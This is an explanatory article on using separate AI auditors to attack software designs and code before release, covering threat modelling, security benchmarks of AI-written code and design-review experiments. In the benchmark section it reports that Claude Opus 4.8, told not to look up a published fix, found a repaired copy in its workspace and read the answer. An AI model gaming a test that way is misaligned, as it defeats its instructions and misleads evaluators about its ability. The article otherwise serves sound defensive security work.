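# Adversarial audits of AI-built software: using a separate AI system to attack designs and code before release

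## What an adversarial audit is and why AI-built software gets one

An adversarial audit of AI-built software is a review in which one AI system attacks another's work before release. AI models now write a large share of new software. The author model takes a request in ordinary language, plans the system, writes the code and submits the result for approval. A second system, the auditor, receives the plan or the code with instructions to find flaws, especially any that an outsider could exploit. Companies have long paid specialists to attack their products before release, and in these audits an AI model does that job.

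An adversarial audit is a review done before release by a reviewer that is separate from the author and instructed to find fault. The reviewer is separate because the author model's conversation is full of reasons for its choices, and a reader who starts from those reasons is likely to accept them. The instruction to find fault makes the reviewer's job to produce a list of problems instead of an approval, though the reviewer may also report faults that do not exist. Auditing before release keeps repairs easy, since a fix means editing a document or some lines of code, and no user has yet been at risk.

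### One change and its two audits

Suppose a dental clinic wants to let patients download their invoices from its website. The author model first writes a design document, a plan of the system's components, data flows and rules. Under this plan, the patient's browser sends an invoice number to the clinic's server, and the server sends back the matching file. One rule limits downloads to patients who have signed in. After the clinic's developers accept the plan, the author model writes the code and opens a pull request, a set of proposed code changes that someone reviews before merging them into the program.

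| Stage | What exists | Audit |
|---|---|---|
| Request | A sentence from the clinic | None |
| Design document | Components, data flows, rules | The auditor attacks the plan |
| Code | A draft of the feature, with tests | None yet, as the author model is still changing it |
| Pull request | The proposed changes, ready for review | The auditor attacks the code |
| Release | A feature that patients use | Too late for an adversarial audit |

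The clinic's plan requires patients to sign in but doesn't check that an invoice belongs to the patient who requests it. A signed-in patient who changes the invoice number in the request from 1042 to 1043 gets someone else's bill. This is a vulnerability, a defect that an attacker can use to do something the system should not allow. A misspelt heading on the invoice is also a defect, but it isn't a vulnerability because an attacker can't use it.

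An auditor can search for such mistakes methodically by drawing up a threat model, a structured list of ways to attack the system, based on its design. For the invoices, the list might include a patient who guesses other people's invoice numbers and a thief who uses a computer where a patient is still signed in. Many attacks on the list happen at a trust boundary, where data passes from a part of the system that the clinic does not control to a part that it does. The invoice number crosses a trust boundary when the browser sends it to the server. The server has to check the number because the patient can send any number.

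A finding is any problem that an auditor reports, whether or not it turns out to be real. For example, an auditor might report that the server does not check who owns an invoice. This becomes a confirmed finding when someone signs in as one patient and downloads another's invoice, or when the software's maintainers accept the report. It would be a false alarm if the file store already refused such requests.

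Recall and precision measure how well an auditor performs. Suppose the clinic's code has ten real defects and the auditor reports eight findings. Six each identify a different real defect, and two are false alarms. Recall is the share of real defects that the auditor reports, here six out of ten, or 60%. Precision is the share of findings that are real, here six out of eight, or 75%. Reporting every faint suspicion tends to raise recall and lower precision. Recall is harder to measure because nobody has a complete list of the defects in a real program, so researchers use programs with known defects or plant some themselves.

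### Where the definition stops

A model that rereads its own code in the same conversation is checking its own work, even if the user tells it to be ruthless. Its plan and justifications are still in its context, so it is not a separate reviewer.

The definition is less clear when a company has a model audit its own work in a fresh session, without the conversation that produced the work. The new session doesn't contain the earlier reasoning in favor of the choices already made. But the model's training is the same, so it may overlook the same weaknesses when auditing the work that it tends to overlook when creating it. Whether this reviewer is "separate" depends on whether the word refers to the conversation or to the model. It seems best to count the fresh session as an adversarial audit, in its weakest form, because excluding it would assume that a different model finds more problems,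 which would need to be tested in experiments.

Ordinary code review also usually has a separate reviewer, often a colleague, and takes place before the merge, but the reviewer's task is different. A colleague checks whether the change works, is readable and fits the rest of the program, and may or may not consider attackers. Automated tests are narrower still, because they only compare the program's behaviour with what somebody thought to specify. In the clinic's case, a test would sign in as a patient, request that patient's invoice and pass, even though the vulnerability was still there.

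Rule-based static analysis examines code without running it. *AI-Driven Code Analysis*, from the Washington policy research institute CSIS, explains that the conventional form works by pattern matching. This suits mistakes that look alike across programs, such as an outdated encryption function. But a general rule cannot cover who may see which invoice at a particular clinic unless someone writes that in. An auditor can read the design document and compare it with the code. It can also run a static analyser as one of its tools, so the two methods are often used together.

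Penetration testing attacks a running system, usually from outside and with its real configuration, to show what an intruder could do. An adversarial audit starts from the plan or the source code. The auditor may run a private copy of the program to confirm a finding, which resembles penetration testing, but the copy has no users and the software has not yet been released. Red-teaming an AI model tests whether the model itself can be made to misbehave, for instance by coaxing it into giving dangerous instructions, and a model that passes every such test can still write an invoice feature that leaks data.

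### How often AI-written code is insecure

Veracode's *GenAI Code Security Report* (July 2026) reports that AI writes roughly half of the code developers commit in teams that have adopted AI coding tools. Google puts the share at about 75% of its own new code, which engineers review, according to *Capability Without Security* by the security company Checkmarx. Several companies have measured how secure such code is, but nearly all of them have products or services that a bad result would help to sell.

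Veracode, which sells code scanners, ran its own study with 80 code-completion tasks. Each task was a single function with part of the body missing and a comment describing what the missing part should do. Every task had at least one secure and one insecure solution. The tasks covered four kinds of flaw in four programming languages, with five tasks for each combination. The models were given only the code and an instruction to complete it, with no mention of security, and Veracode graded the answers with its own scanner. In the July 2026 round, eleven models produced secure solutions in 56% of tasks on average, compared with 55% in the company's first report a year earlier. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored highest at 68%, and six of the eleven models scored between 50% and 53%. Almost every answer compiled. Average pass rates ranged from 12% to 87% depending on the kind of flaw, which made far more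 difference than the choice of model.

This result does not show that 44% of all AI-written code is vulnerable, although Veracode comes close to saying so when it applies the failure rate to "half a codebase". The company tested places where a programmer can make a security mistake, and most lines of a program are not such places. The test also left out the surrounding program, so the models often lacked the information to distinguish user input from text from a safe source. Veracode did not test whether the code worked as intended, although a manual check of a small sample found very few answers that were secure only because they did nothing useful.

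The test is too lenient in other respects. It leaves out flaws whose repair depends on knowledge of the particular application, such as the clinic's missing ownership check. *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy* (Vonk, 2026) gives a real example from a website that the developer Jeroen Vonk built with Claude Opus 5.5. In one spot, the site's search feature uses an unsafe method to insert text into the page, on the assumption that an outside search library has already made the text harmless. Vonk doubts that any of Veracode's tests would catch such an assumption.

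Newer models score higher on average on the same kind of test, but the best score has barely moved in a year. In October 2026 Veracode (2026) announced an average of 62%, with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol tied for first at 73%. Veracode called this a record that broke a "previous high of 68%", but the July report lists GPT-5 Mini, the leader in 2025, at 72%. That one-point gain is less than the 1.25 points a single task is worth on an 80-task test. The rise in the average is also hard to interpret. Vonk points out that Veracode tested 18 models in October and 11 in July, and that newer, stronger entrants could lift the average without any one model improving.

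Vonk also found that the October breakdowns by flaw and by language average 50% and 53%, well below the headline figure. The July figures have the same gap, probably because the breakdowns include older models, since Veracode's charts go back to 2023. If so, the breakdowns also understate any improvement in the newest models.

In a second study, from July 2026, Ilya Kabanov of the research organisation The Weather Report tested both whether the code worked and whether it was safe. Checkmarx, which sells application security products, initiated and funded the study, and states that The Weather Report kept full control of the design, analysis and conclusions. Kabanov gave 200 tasks to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some tasks came from CyberSecEval, a benchmark of short code snippets. The rest came from SusVibes, which places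 the model inside a real open-source project at a point where the project once had a vulnerability.

Lagonsin (2026), in *AI coding models make working code, not secure code*, reports that the four models solved 83% to 95% of the tasks, up from 44% to 61% for an earlier generation. Only 24% to 36% of the answers both worked and avoided the flaw that the task was built to expose. Checkmarx presents the same 24% to 36% as a share of the working code alone, which would put the share of all answers between 20% and 34%. On either reading, most of the working code was vulnerable. The gap between working and secure code had widened since the earlier generation, because the models had improved much more at making code work than at making it secure.

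All four of those models now have successors. *Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass*, published in November 2026 by Endor Labs, which also sells code security, covers one of the newest. On Endor Labs' tasks, Anthropic's coding agent running Fable 5.2 produced working code 64.8% of the time and passed the security measure 36.9% of the time, level with Fable 5.1. The tasks and set-up differ from Kabanov's, so the figures can't be compared directly, but they give no sign that the problem has gone away.

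Endor Labs threw out 63 of the model's solutions because the model had recalled the project's published fix from its training data. Benchmarks built from past vulnerabilities are prone to this problem. Endor Labs' *Recall not reasoning* describes a related case from the SusVibes benchmark, in which Claude Opus 4.8, told not to look up the existing fix, found a repaired copy of the program elsewhere in its workspace and read the answer there. Such leaks make models look safer than they are. Endor Labs also found that some SusVibes tests were unreliable, which can raise or lower a score. The SusVibes team has since released a stronger set of tasks.

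Vulnerability rates are lower for everyday programming requests. For AppSec Santa's *AI code security study 2026* (2026), one researcher gave each of six models 89 tasks, such as building a login form or handling a file upload, without mentioning security. Five open-source tools scanned the 534 answers, and the researcher checked every finding. About one answer in four had at least one confirmed vulnerability. Even a modest rate per piece adds up over a whole program. *AI generated code found to produce predictable weaknesses* (Bushell-Embling, 2026) reports that Secure Code Warrior, which sells security training for developers, examined 1,760 complete codebases by 16 models and found an average of 15 confirmed vulnerabilities in each, 4.3 of them severe.

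Kabanov tried a simpler remedy than an audit, which is to ask the author model for secure code in the first place. According to Lagonsin, a general instruction to follow security best practice added only 1 to 8 percentage points on the SusVibes tasks. Telling the models to reason harder did not improve security and halved the number of working solutions. Separate steps helped more. Requiring the models to write a threat model before the code raised the share of working and secure answers to between 43% and 49%, and a dedicated security review afterwards raised it to between 47% and 56%.

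These two steps happen at about the same stages as the two audits, but there is no separate reviewer when the author model writes its own threat model. Most of the improvement came from the threat model, and the review added a few points. About half the tasks still failed.

Kabanov attributes the vulnerabilities to the models' failure to apply defences they could often name when asked. In several cases, a model described the exact defence in its planning notes and then wrote the vulnerable version anyway. If this explanation is right, a model that writes insecure code may still be able to recognise the flaw when asked about it separately, as in an adversarial audit.

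The shortage of human reviewers adds to the demand for these audits. *AI verification bottleneck*, by the security consultancy SRLabs, argues that AI tools increase both the volume of code and the work of reviewing it, while security teams do not grow at the same rate. It cites a survey in which only 48% of respondents always check their AI-assisted code before committing it, but advises readers to trust the direction of such numbers more than their exact values. Using a model for some of the review replaces staff time with computing. Kabanov's tasks cost four to five times as much to run with the threat model and security review as with code generation alone.

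## Auditing the design before any code exists

Most of the improvement in Kabanov's tests came from having the author model write a threat model before the code. In a design audit, a separate auditor writes the threat model instead. It reads the design document, works out how the parts of the system connect, and looks for ways to attack them.

Human reviewers spend a lot of time at this stage. *Development of Automated Software Design Document Review Methods Using Large Language Models* (Fukuda, Nakagawa and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis of 5,546 software projects in finance and insurance. Teams spent an average of 5.5 hours reviewing architectural design documents for each thousand lines of code in a new system.

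In *On the usefulness of LLM-generated threat descriptions*, Verreydt, Van Landuyt and colleagues break threat modelling into four questions: what the team is building, what can go wrong, what to do about it, and whether the work was good enough. An AI auditor can draft answers to the first three. Answering the fourth requires a standard for comparison, such as a list of known defects or a threat model by human experts. Researchers have tried both, with very different results.

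### What the auditor starts from

AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, offers a service called AWS Security Agent that can audit designs. According to AWS's *Document history*, the service appeared in December 2025 and gained threat modelling in June 2026. It audits designs through threat modelling and design review, both of which AWS still classed as previews that June.

AWS's *Create a threat model* describes two kinds of input, which a team can supply separately or together. The agent uses design documents to see what to concentrate on and source code to understand the existing system. It can work from documents alone to look for threats to a system that has no code yet. If it has both, it reads the code first and then examines the proposed change. The dental clinic would benefit from supplying both, because its plan for invoices depends on the website's existing sign-in page.

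AWS (2026) announced that developers can also start a threat model from inside a coding tool such as Claude Code. The auditor can then attack a plan in the same program where the author model just wrote it.

The format of the documents can matter too. At Fujitsu, the Japanese company where Fukuda's team works, 41 of the 47 standard documents for architectural design contain tables. When the team converted tables to plain comma-separated text, GPT often could not distinguish headings from values. A format that marks the headings raised the accuracy of defect detection by 0.43 to 0.63, where 1 is perfect. Newer models probably read tables better, but an auditor can still miss a rule if the document is badly converted.

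### Drawing the data flows and trust boundaries

The auditor first turns the document into a description of the system, which AWS's *Review threats from a threat model* calls the system overview. It covers the components, the data moving between them, the protections at each step and the places where data crosses a trust boundary. It also lists sensitive data and any security assumptions the agent has made.

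For the clinic, the overview would list the patient's browser, the clinic's server and the store of invoice files as components. It would mark the trust boundary between the browser and the server, where sign-in is the only protection, and show that the server fetches files from the store. The auditor might list as an assumption that the file store returns any invoice the server requests.

Before reading any threats, a developer who knows that the file store makes its own checks can correct the assumption that it does not. If the overview does not match the real system, AWS advises users to add code or fuller documents and run the agent again. Otherwise the agent may find threats to a system different from the one being built.

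### Applying the six STRIDE categories

To search for threats, the auditor needs some idea of what attackers do. Many threat models use STRIDE, a list of six threat categories named for their initials.

| Category | What the attacker does | Example at the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretends to be someone else | A thief signs in with a patient's stolen password |
| Tampering | Changes data or code without permission | An intruder alters the amount on a stored invoice |
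| Repudiation | Denies an action that nobody can prove | A patient denies downloading a file, and the server kept no log |
| Information disclosure | Obtains data that should be private | A patient changes 1042 to 1043 and reads another patient's bill |
| Denial of service | Makes the system unusable | A program floods the server with download requests |
| Elevation of privilege | Gains rights that belong to others | A patient reaches the page where staff edit invoices |

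Verreydt and colleagues show the usual way to apply the list, using a table from a textbook by the threat-modelling specialist Adam Shostack. The table matches the categories to the kinds of element in a system. The analyst goes through the system one element at a time, checking for the threats that apply to each. For a person or system outside the team's control, such as the patient, these are spoofing and repudiation. For a running program, such as the clinic's server, they are all six. For a data flow or a data store, they are tampering, information disclosure and denial of service.

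The clinic's plan has one patient, one server, one file store and two connections between them, which gives the auditor 17 questions to ask. Most have uninteresting answers, but asking how the server could disclose information leads the auditor to the missing ownership check. An attack can fit several categories. For example, a patient who alters a request to read another patient's bill is both tampering with data and exposing private information. Filing such a threat under the wrong category does little harm as long as it is on the list.

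Conventional software can already apply these questions to a diagram mechanically, producing a line such as "User can be spoofed" for every user in it. A language model can take the system's purpose into account. In an example from Verreydt and colleagues, a model examined a design for unlocking a device by facial recognition and described an attacker who holds up a good photograph or video of the owner.

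### What the auditor reports

AWS's agent writes each threat in a fixed form that names the attacker, the action, the consequence and the conditions that make the attack possible. It adds a severity level, one or more STRIDE categories and a recommendation. For the clinic, the attacker would be a signed-in patient, the action would be a request with someone else's invoice number, and the consequence would be a breach of privacy. The agent would recommend having the server check that the invoice belongs to the account. If the team supplied source code, the report also links the threat to particular files.

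A person then marks each threat as open, resolved or dismissed, and can also change its severity or add threats that the agent missed. AWS's guides describe this output in detail but give no recall or precision figures for it.

Design findings are hard to confirm because there is no program to attack. Someone who knows the system has to judge whether each threat is real, which is difficult if the description is vague. Verreydt and colleagues argue that a useful description identifies the design flaw and a remedy, explains why the threat matters, and fits the system at hand. Some of the AI-written threats they examined did not meet these criteria. ChatGPT warned that attackers might repeatedly try different facial measurements and recommended limiting the number of attempts, which is stock advice for almost any login. STRIDE-GPT, an open-source threat-modelling tool, mistook a defence for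 a threat when it listed an instruction to log all authentication attempts.

Poor threat models can also look convincing. In 2026 the blog Shostack + Friends called an AI-written example from a technology magazine "a bad threat model" that was credible enough to persuade a non-expert. One objection was that the example started with the assets at risk and the likely attackers, which the blog considers a dated approach, instead of the four questions. A clinic without a security specialist would have trouble telling such a model from a good one.

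### Checking a design against written rules

AWS's design review instead compares the documents with security requirements that the organisation has switched on. AWS supplies some of these, including sets based on published standards such as the payment card industry's, and the organisation can add its own. One of AWS's examples is a rule that sessions with access to personal data must time out quickly. According to AWS's *Create a design review*, a review accepts up to five files, totalling no more than six megabytes, and usually takes minutes.

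The agent gives each requirement one of four verdicts: "compliant", "non-compliant", "not applicable" (the rule does not concern this kind of system), or "insufficient data" (the documents lack the information needed to decide). The last verdict is useful because it shows the team which questions the documents leave unanswered.

AWS re:Post's *Shift Left or Fall Behind* illustrates this with a hypothetical design document for account sharing, which explains how a user invites collaborators but not how long a shared session lasts. In a design review, the agent flags this gap before anyone writes the code. Otherwise, the team might learn months later, from a penetration test, that shared sessions never expire.

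The design review is only partly an adversarial audit. The agent checks the design against existing rules, so it can miss an attack that no rule covers. Threat modelling is closer to one because the agent has to imagine the attack. The two work well together, and AWS re:Post suggests giving an existing threat model to the design review as extra material.

### Three kinds of design defect

Whether an auditor can find a design defect depends heavily on what it has read. *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review* (Farrag, 2026) gives examples of three kinds of defect, all from one design for a system that handles chat commands.

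| Kind of defect | Example | Where the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Visible in the document | The text announces ten events, but the list has twelve | In the document |
| Omitted decision | The design requires event logging but leaves out the agreed rule that tests must not write to disk | In the conversation, perhaps with a clue in the document |
| Contradicted agreement | The developer asked for pending commands to expire after 60 seconds, and the design gives them five minutes | In the conversation only |

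The expiry time is the hardest case. Suppose a developer and the author model agree on 60 seconds, but the author model writes "five minutes" in the design document. An auditor who reads only the document finds a clear and complete rule, and five minutes is a reasonable limit for many systems. So the auditor approves the design, although every pending command will stay open five times as long as the developer wanted.

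Later checks may miss the mistake, because if the author model builds what the document specifies, an auditor that compares the code with the design will find that they match. To catch it, a reviewer has to see the original agreement, which could be in the conversation itself or in a separate list of requirements. AWS's design review would catch it if the organisation had a written rule that commands expire within a minute, but many agreements concern a single feature and never become a general rule.

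The omitted decision is easier to spot because the design still mentions event logging. A careful reader might ask how the tests avoid filling the disk with logs, even without knowing that the team has already decided this.

### The Elephant-Goldfish experiment

Farrag's examples come from an experiment on a review method from Google, which Rensin's essay *Elephants, Goldfish and the New Golden Age of Software Engineering* introduced in April 2026. One AI session, the elephant, develops the design in a long conversation with a developer. Another, the goldfish, starts with no memory of that conversation, reads the finished design document and explains what it means. If the goldfish can't follow the document, whoever writes the code from it probably won't be able to either.

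In October 2026 Google released a plugin that audits a software design in five stages: a high-level review, a comprehension test, a technical critique, a second high-level review and a check that the design is ready to build. The plugin then merges the results into one report for the developer.

Farrag, of the University of East London, published the experiment in November 2026. It used 47 public design documents from 31 software projects. An AI agent planted nine defects in each document, three of each kind. For each document, a separate AI session wrote a conversation of about 2,000 words in which the developer and the elephant agreed on the design. Each omitted or contradicted decision appeared once in the conversation, among seven or eight other agreements that the document followed.

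Farrag then compared several reviewers, all in new sessions. Two used the same Anthropic Opus model in a single pass, with the same instructions naming the kinds of defect to look for. One received only the document, and the other also received the conversation, presented as its own earlier exchange with the developer. Farrag ran both reviewers three times per document. Google's five-stage review, which received only the document, ran once per document with Opus and once with MiMo, a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi.

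| Reviewer | Omitted decisions found | Contradicted agreements found | Visible defects found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single review with the conversation (Opus) | 94.8% | 98.3% | 87.5% |
| Single review of the document alone (Opus) | 62.4% | 0.2% | 88.4% |
| Five-stage review of the document alone (Opus) | 53.9% | 1.4% | 79.4% |
| Five-stage review of the document alone (MiMo) | 54.6% | 4.3% | 83.0% |

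The clearest result is that giving the reviewer the conversation raised its recall of omitted decisions by about 32 percentage points, or roughly one more omission found per document. The reviewer with the conversation did better on 36 of the 47 documents and worse on one.

Repeating the review without the conversation would not have closed the gap. Farrag examined 140 cases in which two document-only runs had missed an omission. The third run found it in 11 of them, while the reviewer with the conversation found it in 121. Many omitted decisions evidently leave too little trace in the document for any reader to notice.

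Farrag built the near-zero score on contradicted agreements into the test by discarding, during preparation, any planted contradiction that a reviewer could spot from the document alone. The 98.3% score is more informative because it shows that the model could reliably compare a document with an agreement when it had both.

Access to the conversation made no real difference to how well the reviewer found visible defects. This is a little surprising, since the usual argument for fresh sessions is that a reviewer who knows the author's reasons will accept them too readily. But the experiment is a weak test of that argument. The scripted conversations stated each decision plainly, whereas a real one might contain reversals and long defences of a bad idea. The reviewer also hadn't written the design, though its instructions implied that it had taken part.

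The length of the conversation did not seem to matter much. When Farrag padded it to about 10,000 words for 15 documents, the reviewer still found 92% of the omitted decisions. Farrag suggests that a short record of decisions might work as well as a full conversation and take less reading, but did not test this. Someone would have to keep the record accurate as the requirements changed.

#### Five stages against one

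The five-stage review with Opus took about nine minutes per document, five times as long as the single review of the document alone. It found 44.9% of all planted defects, compared with 50.4% for the single review. The longer review did not find more defects under either matching procedure, but the statistical evidence that it was worse depends on how strictly the judges matched findings to defects.

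The single reviewer may have found more partly because its instructions named the kinds of defect to look for. Farrag therefore repeated the single review about a week later with a general request. This review again found slightly more than the five-stage review, though under one of the two judging procedures the difference was too small to be sure of.

Several short reviews were more efficient than the long one. Three single reviews together found 54.4% of the defects in less than six minutes. However, they produced about 69 findings per document, many of them duplicates, compared with 21 in the five-stage report. Merging the five stages into one report lost some defects that an earlier stage had found. Including the separate stage reports raised recall to 52.0%, although longer reports also give the judges more chances to credit a match by mistake.

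These figures do not settle whether Google's method is worthwhile. Its comprehension test is meant to show whether a newcomer can understand the design, which a count of planted defects does not measure. Farrag also ran the plugin without access to code or a developer to answer its questions, though the plugin allows for both.

The five-stage review took about an hour per document when run with MiMo through different software. Its recall was close to the Opus version's.

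#### Planted and real defects

Planted defects may be easier to find than natural ones. Farrag also collected 11 design documents that each contained a real defect the project's developers later corrected. The single reviewer with the conversation found three of the 11, and the single reviewer with only the document found four. The five-stage review found three with Opus and five with MiMo.

Eleven cases are too few to rank the reviewers, and each had only one attempt. The conversations couldn't help here because they only repeated information from the document. Even so, recall between 27% and 45% is far below the 88% that the single reviewer achieved on planted visible defects. A team would probably see recall below 88% on its own designs.

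The scoring adds some uncertainty because three AI models judged whether a report had identified a given defect, and no independent person checked a sample of their decisions. Farrag did test the judges on made-up material, where they recognised 3,362 of 3,384 findings that correctly described a defect and wrongly credited reports with 26 of 2,256 invented defects. Errors on that scale could not produce the 32-point gap on omitted decisions, but they make the smaller differences between one stage and five less certain.

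### How many known vulnerabilities a threat model covers

Farrag planted general design defects, most of which need not be vulnerabilities. Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026) looked specifically at security in *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*. They tested ThreMoLIA, a threat-modelling tool that they had developed with the telecoms company Ericsson and that ran on OpenAI's GPT-5. They compared it with Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool, which derives threats from a diagram using a fixed library.

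Both tools examined two programs deliberately built with vulnerabilities for training. AzureGoat, a cloud application, has seven known vulnerabilities, and VulnBank, an imitation bank, has 63. The tools received diagrams and descriptions of each system but no code. An expert counted a vulnerability as covered if a threat in the tool's output described it or the condition that made it possible.

ThreMoLIA covered 65 of the 70 vulnerabilities and Microsoft's tool covered 39. ThreMoLIA's figure combines two runs on VulnBank that had extra project documentation. With only the diagram for VulnBank, it still covered 53. Ten of the vulnerabilities involved the bank's AI customer support, and Microsoft's tool missed all of them. Of the other 60, ThreMoLIA covered 55 and Microsoft's tool covered 39, so the newer tool's advantage does not come only from knowing about AI.

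But Adamov and colleagues did not count false alarms. They reasoned that the number of possible threats is unlimited, so a threat can be valid even if the program has no matching vulnerability. That is defensible for a threat model, which is partly meant to list attacks the design already resists. However, a tool could improve its score by producing a longer list, and the result doesn't show how much a developer would have to read to find the 65 useful entries. Both training programs are public, so GPT-5's training data may have included material about them. The researchers changed the programs' names to reduce this risk, but a model might still recognise a familiar design.

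### Why comparison with experts gives a worse result

Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues (2025) reached a much less favourable conclusion in *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools*. They collected 56 threat models from six AI tools for two systems that use biometric authentication, such as face recognition. They also built four comparison sets of threats from the work of human threat modellers, including novices and experts. Software then matched the AI-written threats to the human ones by similarity of meaning.

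The threats the AI tools identified resembled those identified by humans to some extent, but the tools performed poorly overall, especially on threats that experts had found. The prompt affected the results about as much as the underlying model's reasoning ability did. A newer model might therefore do better, but a team could lose much of the benefit by prompting it badly.

Both results can be right because the two studies tested for different kinds of flaws. Training programs such as VulnBank mostly contain well-known flaws because they are built to teach people about them. AzureGoat's list, for example, includes database injection and a missing ownership check like the clinic's. A broad list of common threats will cover many such flaws. An expert who studies an unusual biometric system may think of an attack that depends on how its parts fit together, which a list of common threats is much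 less likely to include.

The scoring also differed. Adamov's expert could accept a general threat that described the condition behind a vulnerability. Mollaeefar's software looked for threats similar to those people had written, so it could miss a match in unfamiliar wording and would give no credit for a real threat those people had overlooked. The tools' true performance may lie between the two results.

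A third study suggests that AI models' success at identifying threats depends heavily on how precise their answers have to be. *ACSE-Eval* (Munshi, Pathak and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI models could reproduce security engineers' threat models for 100 cloud systems from the code that sets up each system. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 recovered between 95% and 99% of the engineers' STRIDE categories. It recovered only 43% to 50% of their labels from MITRE ATT&CK, a much finer catalogue of attackers' techniques.

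Most systems face some threat in nearly all of the six broad categories, so a model that automatically listed all six would score well without understanding the system. With ATT&CK, a model must identify the particular technique, though the lower score may partly reflect difficulty recalling the catalogue's codes. Newer models have since replaced all those in the study.

*Extracting Threats from System Descriptions with LLMs* reports similar results for OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Anthropic's Sonnet. It used 24 system descriptions with 745 known threats. The models found plausible threats, including some missing from the list, but their work lacked the depth and reliability of expert threat models. A team without a specialist can use an AI threat model to cover the common attacks quickly, but high coverage of a training program doesn't show that it will find unusual ones.

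### What an instruction to attack does to a document

An auditor's findings are only useful if acting on them improves the design. In *TriAdReview*, Zhou, Dai and Ling (2026) tested a system in which the author model revises its document after reviewer models attack it. DeepSeek v4 Pro wrote the first version. One reviewer, agnes-2.0-flash, was told to act as a "devil's advocate" and challenge the engineering decisions. Another, mimo-v2.5-pro, was the "proposal destroyer" and looked for ways the proposed system could crash or lose data.

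If DeepSeek rejected one of agnes's suggestions, mimo settled the dispute, but if DeepSeek rejected one of mimo's, DeepSeek itself decided. DeepSeek then revised the document, and the process ran for two rounds. The researchers gave the system five writing tasks and repeated each five times. For comparison, DeepSeek did the tasks alone, with no review or revision.

AI judges scored each document out of 50 for completeness, technical depth, feasibility, novelty and clarity. The full system raised the average score by 10.1%, from 23.8 to 26.2, but the effect varied greatly between tasks.

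| Task | Change in score with adversarial review |
|---|---|
| Security audit | +27.6% |
| Code generation | +20.8% |
| Architecture design | +15.6% |
| Proposal review | −0.8% |
| Requirements analysis | −7.5% |

Requirements analysis means working out everything a system has to do. The devil's advocate proposed cutting necessary parts, such as a module for real-time sentiment analysis, and the documents became shorter with each revision. Their average completeness score fell from 4.4 to 2.8 out of 10. The review created what Farrag calls omitted decisions.

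Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the different purposes of the tasks. A first draft of an architecture often contains unnecessary components, which a hostile reviewer is good at finding, whereas a list of requirements is more likely to be too short. Telling the devil's advocate to look for missing requirements instead helped somewhat, but the result was still worse than with no review.

The size of these effects is very uncertain, partly because the scoring models also took part in the process. DeepSeek, the main judge, had written and revised the documents. The second judge, mimo, had reviewed them, and its scores rose by only 2.7% on average, a difference that could be due to chance. Nearly half of the gain in DeepSeek's scores was for novelty, which matters little in a secure design.

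The reviewers also saw only the first 3,000 characters of each document, roughly a page. They could not find faults beyond that point, and they may have reported things as missing that appeared later in the text.

The experiment also can't separate the effect of telling the reviewer to attack from the effect of extra revision, which might account for some of the improvement. DeepSeek had two chances to revise after the hostile reviews and none when it worked alone, and no version of the test had a friendly reviewer for every task.

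The drop in completeness is still a good reason not to let an author model act on every finding automatically. DeepSeek could reject suggestions, and the rulings favored it in 58% of the 212 disputes, but the requirements documents lost necessary parts anyway. A developer who knows what the system must do can reject such cuts.

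## Auditing the code

An auditor reading a design document has to infer how the program will work. Once the author model has written the code, the auditor can open the function that handles a request and see which checks the function makes. But while a design may run to a few pages, the finished program can have thousands of files, so the auditor has to choose which ones to read.

### How an auditor works through a program

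Airbnb uses an AI agent to review its code for security problems, as Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri (2026) describe in *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth*. The agent can read a file, list the contents of a folder and search for files by name. It uses these tools in a loop of up to 60 turns, choosing each step based on what it has just read.

When the agent searches existing code, it first maps the program's entry points, trust boundaries and dangerous operations. Entry points are where requests or data arrive from outside, such as the web address that accepts an invoice number. Dangerous operations include database queries and system commands.

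The agent then follows data from the entry points to the dangerous operations, a technique known as taint analysis. For example, a search box might pass a patient's words into a database query. If the program inserts them unchanged, an attacker can type text that changes what the query does. The agent checks whether any step before the query makes the text harmless.

Taint analysis misses some attacks because the harmful request looks normal. For example, a request for invoice 1043 may contain a valid invoice number but come from someone who isn't allowed to see that invoice. The agent therefore also checks that each entry point has a working control on who may use it.

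AWS says its Security Agent begins a review of a whole program by reading all the code and building a security model of it. A coordinating agent then sends specialised agents to the riskiest parts, each with a list of adversarial questions to answer. These agents can follow leads into other files.

In one of AWS's examples, the agent found a database procedure that an attacker could manipulate through its input. A conventional scanner would have flagged only that procedure, but the agent traced the problem to a shared checking function whose five sets of rules all allowed single quotation marks. The developers could then repair the shared function instead of a single procedure. The agent also found another procedure that skipped that function altogether.

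Before reporting suspicious code, the auditor works out how someone could attack it. Airbnb's agent reports the file, the lines, a code excerpt, an explanation and a suggested repair. It also rates the severity and its own confidence, and leaves out findings with confidence below 0.7. AWS's findings separate what the agent confirmed in the code from what it could not verify, such as the customer's network setup.

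### An attack that one added line makes possible

Suppose the dental clinic has repaired its download feature, so the server now checks that an invoice belongs to the patient who requests it. The program also has an older function, `emailInvoice`, which sends a given invoice to a given email address. Only the clinic's monthly billing job has ever used it, so it makes no checks of its own. Patients now ask for a button that emails them an invoice, and the author model adds one line to the list of web addresses:

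```
  GET   /invoices/{number}         patientOwnsInvoice   downloadInvoice
+ POST  /invoices/{number}/email                        emailInvoice
```

Each line gives a web address, any check that the server makes, and the function that runs. The plus sign marks the new line.

The auditor notes that the change creates an entry point. Requests to it contain an invoice number and an email address, and the patient can set both to anything. The auditor traces both values into `emailInvoice`, which fetches the invoice from the file store and sends it.

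The download line has the check `patientOwnsInvoice`, and the new line has none. That alone doesn't prove a vulnerability, because the check could be somewhere else. The auditor looks inside `emailInvoice` and then at the rules that cover every address on the website. It finds only a rule that patients must sign in.

A signed-in patient can request invoice 1043, supply their own email address and receive someone else's bill. The auditor reports the line, describes the attack and recommends adding `patientOwnsInvoice` to that line.

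An auditor could make three kinds of mistake in this example, all of which turned up in Airbnb's tests. It could decide that one line is too small to matter. It could see the check on the download line and assume that it covers both lines. Or it could report that the two lines are inconsistent, which sounds like a tidiness problem, without working out that a patient can steal bills.

### Reviewing a change or searching the whole program

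The clinic's auditor started from one new line in a pull request and opened other files only to understand that line. An auditor that searches a whole repository, the folder holding a program's code and its history, has no such starting point.

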